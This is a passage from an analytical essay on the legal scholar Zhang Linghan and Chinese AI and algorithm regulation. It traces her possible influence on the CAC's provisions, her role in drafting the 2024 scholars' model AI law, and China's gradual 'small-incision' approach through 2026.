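|---|---|---|
| Right to explanation in commercial decisions (2018) | Article 17; Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The law requires a major effect on the person; her threshold is unclear |
| Supervision of algorithms by risk (2018) | Article 23 | The list of criteria begins with influence on public opinion |
| Due process when authorities automate decisions (2020) | None | The rules govern internet services, not official decisions in general |
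| Assessment and accountability of platforms' algorithms (2021) | Articles 7, 8, 24, 27 and 28; deep synthesis provisions, Article 15 | Companies do much of the assessing themselves; only services that can sway opinion must file |
| Grounds for and limits of penetrating supervision (2022) | Articles 28 and 29; deep synthesis provisions, Article 21 | Companies must supply data and technical help; the clearest limit is the officials' duty of confidentiality |

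The most revealing gap is in the third row, where no rule matches Zhang's proposal. Her concept of algorithmic power covered the public sector as well as companies. Sheehan observes that China's rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. The registry is a good example because it collects information about private algorithms, whereas New York City keeps a directory of the algorithms its own agencies use.

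The rules devote much space to controlling public opinion, which is not among the subjects of her papers from 2018 to 2022. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies control of information as a central goal of both sets of provisions. The deep synthesis provisions require services to keep to the correct political direction and forbid anyone to use those services to harm the national image. Bundtzen (2022), in *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, argues that China is borrowing the reasoning of digital governance to cement its control over online discourse.

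That criticism is fair about Articles 6 and 11 but doesn't account for the articles on couriers and prices. Users also lost a protection between the draft and the final text. Toner and colleagues note that the drafters removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" but kept the one on tags based on unlawful or harmful information. Wang defended the removal, arguing that the wording was too vague to apply. But the final text kept the phrase "positive energy", which is at least as vague.

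### Evidence of influence

Zhang wrote about explanation and risk-based supervision three years before the CAC published its draft, so she could have influenced it, but so could many others. Sheehan traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016. At a forum on the Baidu medical advertising scandal, Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could know whether the company had altered its search results for money. During the CAC's own consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's directory. By 2019, Xu Feng had also listed filing among the tools for regulating algorithms.

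Sheehan's 2024 history of the two rules gives examples of better evidence of influence. Advisers on the recommendation provisions told Sheehan that the article on delivery riders, and the outcry it caused, had led to the protections for workers. Sheehan attributes the ban on monopolistic conduct to the market regulator, which became a signatory between the draft and the final version. Sheehan traces the term "deep synthesis" to a May 2020 report by Tencent's research institute, which wanted a less alarming word than "deepfake". State media had never used the term before then. Sheehan does not name Zhang or trace any article of the rules to her.

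That omission is only weak evidence against her having had a large role in these two rules, because the CAC drafts mostly in private, may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and doesn't always publish who is in its drafting groups. A year earlier, Sheehan had named Zhang among a handful of particularly notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance. This is good evidence that people in the field paid attention to her, but it doesn't link her to any provision.

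The most direct testimony comes from Geopolitechs' *Professor Zhang Linghan*, a newsletter post introducing one of her articles on the rule for AI-generated content. Its writer, a close friend of hers, says that she has "actively contributed" to China's consultations on AI regulation but does not name a rule or a date, so the contribution may have come after 2022. No obvious public record shows that she held a CAC post or a place in either drafting group, and even a signed commentary by her on the two sets of provisions is hard to find. On this evidence, she probably helped to shape the debate from which the CAC drew its ideas, but nobody has shown that she was the source of a particular article in the provisions.

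## From platform rules to AI law: 2023 to 2026

Zhang's part in the scholars' draft, the model AI law of March 2024, is much better documented, because the draft names her as one of its writers. By then she had turned from platforms to the AI models behind their services. The title of her article on deep synthesis governance (深度合成治理的逻辑更新与体系迭代) refers to updating its logic and iterating its system. In 2023 she also published an article on the legal position and layered governance of generative AI. She returned to the idea of iteration in her writing on AI law in 2024 and 2026.

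### From services to models

In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) calls the service provider the "regulatory nexus" of the deep synthesis regime. Besides labelling and filing, the provider must correct misinformation and ensure that its technology suppliers and users follow the rules. The platform has much the same position in any scheme of platform accountability, because it stands between the public and the software and the regulator can easily identify it.

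This suits a face-swapping app, whose maker knows what the tool does and can guess how people will misuse it. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same model can draft a contract, write code and keep a lonely teenager company. Zhang describes such models as foundational tools rather than separate services, and their risks, from misinformation and bias to economic disruption, may appear unpredictably in many settings. A fault in the model may turn up in every product built on it, so a regulator that looks only at finished services has to find the same fault in each one.

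*人工智能生成内容标识制度的逻辑更新与制度优化* (2024), an article on labelling AI-generated content, argues that the old ways of sorting what users post no longer work. It proposes labels that indicate the quality of a text as well as its source, and makes model developers and service providers responsible for them because they know more than readers do. Stating the source is easy to automate, but grading quality is much harder because the company would need a way to know whether each answer is true.

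Regulators also had a bureaucratic reason to focus on services. Zhang and most of her co-drafters contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a May 2024 symposium on the planned AI law. In it, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law attributes the focus on services to the limits of the CAC's remit. Han thinks an AI law also has to cover products, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

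In her 2026 essay, Zhang distinguishes the model from the service a company offers with it. In her account, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI placed duties mainly at the service level, especially for the security of information content, and left room for development at the model level. The measures kept the existing structures of content governance and platform responsibility and added new mechanisms.

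According to Sheehan, the CAC's draft of April 2023 required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard a chatbot might never meet, and the final version was significantly less restrictive. Even so, developers have less freedom than Zhang's description implies. In October 2023, a standards body proposed tests that covered training data as well as answers, so a duty that formally applies to the service can affect how developers train the model.

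### What the scholars' draft inherits

The scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), lists Zhang first among seven drafters. The others are five legal academics and Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Sheehan counts among the think tanks that contribute to Chinese rulemaking. Global Times, a party newspaper, calls Zhang one of the leading scholars behind the draft. Nobody has published a record of who wrote which article of the draft, so it would be risky to credit her with any particular one.

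Article 7, on accountability, makes developers, providers and users legally answerable for their own activities. Article 94 defines developers as those who develop AI products and services, and providers as those who offer them. Developers are responsible for the quality of training data (Article 45). Providers must tell users what a product does and where it may fail, prevent unlawful content and add labels (Articles 33, 47 and 48). The deep synthesis provisions had already separated service providers from technical supporters, but the draft extends this distinction to products unrelated to online content.

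Developers and providers must both assess a product before release. Under Article 42, the assessment covers bias, the effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The company must keep the report for at least three years and repeat the assessment after any significant change. It may still conduct the assessment itself, as under the Personal Information Protection Law. The platform that charges its regular customers 112 yuan for a kettle would at least have to record whether it had checked for bias against them.

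The draft also has better sanctions for such a case. Article 92 lets prosecutors and consumer organisations sue when a company infringes the rights of many people, so individual customers don't have to. Article 82 lets the authorities confiscate the illegal income and, in serious cases, fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, far more than the recommendation provisions allow.

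The draft keeps filing in a narrower form. Its own registration duty applies to "key AI", which the English translation calls "critical AI", and the definition in Article 50 doesn't mention public opinion. It covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal interests such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models above certain thresholds for computing power, parameters and use. A foundation model is a large model that other companies adapt for their own products. Developers and providers of key AI must assess it at least once a year and report to the authorities (Article 54). Her 2018 paper also discussed supervising algorithms by risk. A licence is necessary only where another law requires one (Article 49). The shop's pricing model would again probably not need to be registered, because an unfair price rarely has a significant impact on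 life, freedom or dignity.

Article 35 covers the right to explanation. People and organisations whose interests AI may significantly affect can ask the provider to explain, reject a decision made by software alone, and have it made again with human participation. Someone buying a kettle would still struggle to show a significant effect. A provider that refuses a request must give its reasons, and the person can go to court (Article 40).

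The rules of 2021 and 2022 had no counterpart to her 2020 article on due process, but the draft does. Under Article 69, a government agency may use an AI decision only as a reference for its own action, so an official would have to decide whether to fine the driver whom a faulty camera had flagged. Article 84 applies the draft to state bodies, but the penalties are an order to correct the fault and discipline for the officials responsible, not the fines that companies face. Article 35 leaves a gap because it directs requests for an explanation to the AI provider, so the driver might be entitled to an explanation from the company that supplied the system but not from the police who used it.

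Couriers may have less protection than under the earlier recommendation provisions, which cover the workers whom a platform dispatches. Article 37 forbids employers to punish or dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI, and requires them to explain their use of AI when they sign a labour contract. A courier without a labour contract, whom Tian's tests of subordination fit badly, could fall outside Article 37.

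### Promoting the industry

In her early work, Zhang treated companies' power as something the law should restrain. The draft is also meant to help those companies grow. Eighteen of its 96 articles promote the industry, twice as many as in the chapter on users' rights. They provide for shared computing power, public data and tax credits. Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided they use it for a different purpose, mark the source and don't unreasonably harm the owner.

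Zhang defends this in the symposium. She describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI and borrows a line from a report on Premier Li Qiang, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She therefore argues that the law should lighten providers' duties and leave room for mistakes. In her account, even the special regime for key AI serves this purpose, because providers of other AI are exempt from it.

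The draft's rules on liability follow the same division. A provider of ordinary AI pays for harm the AI causes if the provider has failed in a duty under the law, while a provider of key AI pays unless it can prove it wasn't at fault (Article 85). This makes a large difference to an injured person because the company holds most of the evidence. Article 87 adds a notice procedure of the kind that ByteDance invoked against iQIYI, but it keeps the words "knows or should know", so a court could still find a provider negligent without a notice.

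Article 93 allows authorities to reduce or waive administrative penalties for a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates and corrects its faults. It also allows lighter criminal penalties if the company admits guilt. This is somewhat consistent with Zhang's desire for companies to take precautions, since it rewards them for doing so. But it could also reward good paperwork, since, as Xiong noted, careful and careless reviews can look alike.

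Some of the draft is stricter. Article 89 allows punitive damages, in serious circumstances, against anyone who knows of a significant safety risk and fails to act. But the draft does fairly little about Zhang's original concern. Shortly before it appeared, Yuan Zeng of Shanghai University complained in *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (2024) that AI governance concentrated on algorithms and neglected the wider duties of those responsible, while private technology capital was becoming the real holder of power in digital space. The draft assigns more duties to named parties, as Yuan wanted, but the subsidies could easily add to the power of the largest companies.

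### Responsibility without control

The most serious objection to extending platform duties to AI models came from Cheng, Zhang's co-drafter. A platform can change its own recommender overnight, but a company whose chatbot runs on somebody else's model often can't change that model at all. Cheng's contribution to the symposium describes a supply chain that runs from suppliers of data and basic tools, through those who process text, images and sound, to distributors and users. Legislators tend to make the service provider liable, although it has little technical control. Cheng thinks that putting the whole burden on the provider discourages innovation and investment.

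Cheng proposes to divide responsibility between those who make foundation models and those who build on them, exempt open-source models, create a notice procedure and specify users' responsibility. The draft contains all four (Articles 86, 87 and 90).

Zhang's own contribution deals with the same problem as Cheng's, though she did not write it as a reply. She wants whoever builds on a foundation model to bear legal responsibility for the result, while the model's provider owes an appropriate duty of care. Article 90 follows this closely. It makes the provider share liability only if it knows or should know that a customer is using the model illegally and fails to act. Providers of open-source models are exempt even then.

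That answer works well for the company that made the model, but much less well for the company that uses it. Suppose a small firm builds a tutoring app on a large model, and the app tells pupils a false and damaging story about a real teacher. The firm is responsible first, though the error may come from training data it has never seen. The model's developer may not be liable under Article 90, because the firm wasn't doing anything illegal that the developer should have noticed. The teacher would need to show that the developer broke some other duty, such as its duty to improve its training data. Article 90 also requires the developer and the firm to have a contract on risks and liability, but the developer will usually have better lawyers and more bargaining power.

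Cheng also wanted simpler filing and cheaper testing for small companies. Surveys had found that they knew little about the existing rules, and Cheng feared that equal treatment would favor their large competitors. The draft gives small companies access to public computing power and data but does not set lighter duties for them. In practice, many would be exempt from the heaviest duties because their products are not key AI.

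Open-source models make the problem of control worse. Han rightly argues that someone who gives a model away can't effectively restrain what others do with it, and the draft excludes free and open-source AI entirely (Article 95). But a firm that puts a free model into a paid product may then be the only company in the chain with duties under the law, even though it didn't train the model.

### One law or many small ones?

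While working on a comprehensive law, Zhang also examined how the existing rules worked. Her 2024 article with Chen Zengbao came from a joint research group of the Hangzhou Internet Court and her university, as part of a project for the Supreme People's Court. It covers disputes over algorithms as well as regulation. More than two years after the recommendation provisions took effect, she and Chen still saw "governance dilemmas" and called for norms that would make algorithms fairer, more transparent and easier to explain.

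They wanted regulation to become more specialised, to fit particular scenarios and to form a coherent system. These aims can conflict, because writing rules for each scenario produces many rules that somebody must then make consistent.

That year Zhang proposed a law in the style of "general provisions" (总则式), a term that recalls the opening part of a civil code, which sets out the rules common to the rest. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?, 2024), she argued that the law should promote development, put people first and draw on the experience of internet legislation. Legislators could then complete the system step by step. In her symposium paper, she called for "iterable" regulation, in which officials classify AI by importance and potential harm and revise the classes as the technology changes.

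Zhou Hui, who presented a rival model law at the symposium, warned that if the criteria for such classes are unclear, companies can't plan and their compliance costs rise. The rival text instead lists the activities that need a licence. Services outside the list must file if they have enough users, and those who only do research and development need not file. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the rival text as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. Zhou's objection has some force, since an official notice that a product is key AI comes too late for someone deciding whether to build it.

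By April 2026 Zhang viewed small rules more favourably. In *Progressive AI regulation*, she describes China's approach as problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative. Regulators respond to concrete risks, look at how people use a technology, and build each measure on earlier ones. For example, the 2025 labelling measures extend the labelling requirements in the deep synthesis provisions.

Her newest example is the interim measures on anthropomorphic AI, which cover companions and other systems that imitate human personalities. Five agencies issued the measures in the spring, and according to the July 2026 newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree, they had taken effect. They require companies to make clear that the user is talking to an AI and to give more protection to vulnerable groups such as minors and the elderly. Zhang sees a new kind of risk, because users may depend on the system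 emotionally even if nothing it tells them is false. The recommendation provisions had already banned models that lead users into addiction, so the concern isn't wholly new.

She concludes that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks and refining the tools. This seems at odds with her role as first-named drafter of a 96-article AI law, though in the same essay she expects the small rules to lead to a more comprehensive, higher-level legal framework, and she reads the word "interim" in the 2023 measures as leaving room for one. That expectation fits her 2024 article better than it fits the scholars' draft. A law of general provisions can be added above specific measures, but the draft has its own fines, liability rules and articles on uses from medicine to self-driving cars.

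The essay doesn't mention the draft. Zhang wrote it for a think tank run by *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, and most of it explains existing policy rather than proposing anything. The omission is therefore poor evidence that she has given up on a comprehensive law, although she is clearly more patient about it than she was in 2024.

Her problem-driven method also has a weakness. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a June 2026 essay, warns against building legislation around lists of risks, an approach that tends to treat AI as uniform and miss differences in development, capability and setting. A regulator that answers each scandal with a new measure may end up with such a list. Zhang's attention to applications addresses differences in setting, but it helps less when a model's abilities change while its uses stay the same.

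China still has no unified AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls the official method "small-incision" legislation, which is close to Zhang's description. The government once expected to move faster. Zheng Zhifeng, another of her co-drafters, notes that the State Council's plan for 2023 included preparing a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. In its 2024 plan, the State Council again expected to submit a draft that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024).

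The signals since then have been mixed. Chambers, a legal directory, reports that recent work has moved away from a standalone law and towards developing AI within the existing legal system. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reports that the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation in 2026, a weaker commitment than submitting a bill. But MLex also reports that the State Council's agenda for the year includes accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, and the justice minister said in March that work on AI law would speed up. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was still calling for faster progress.
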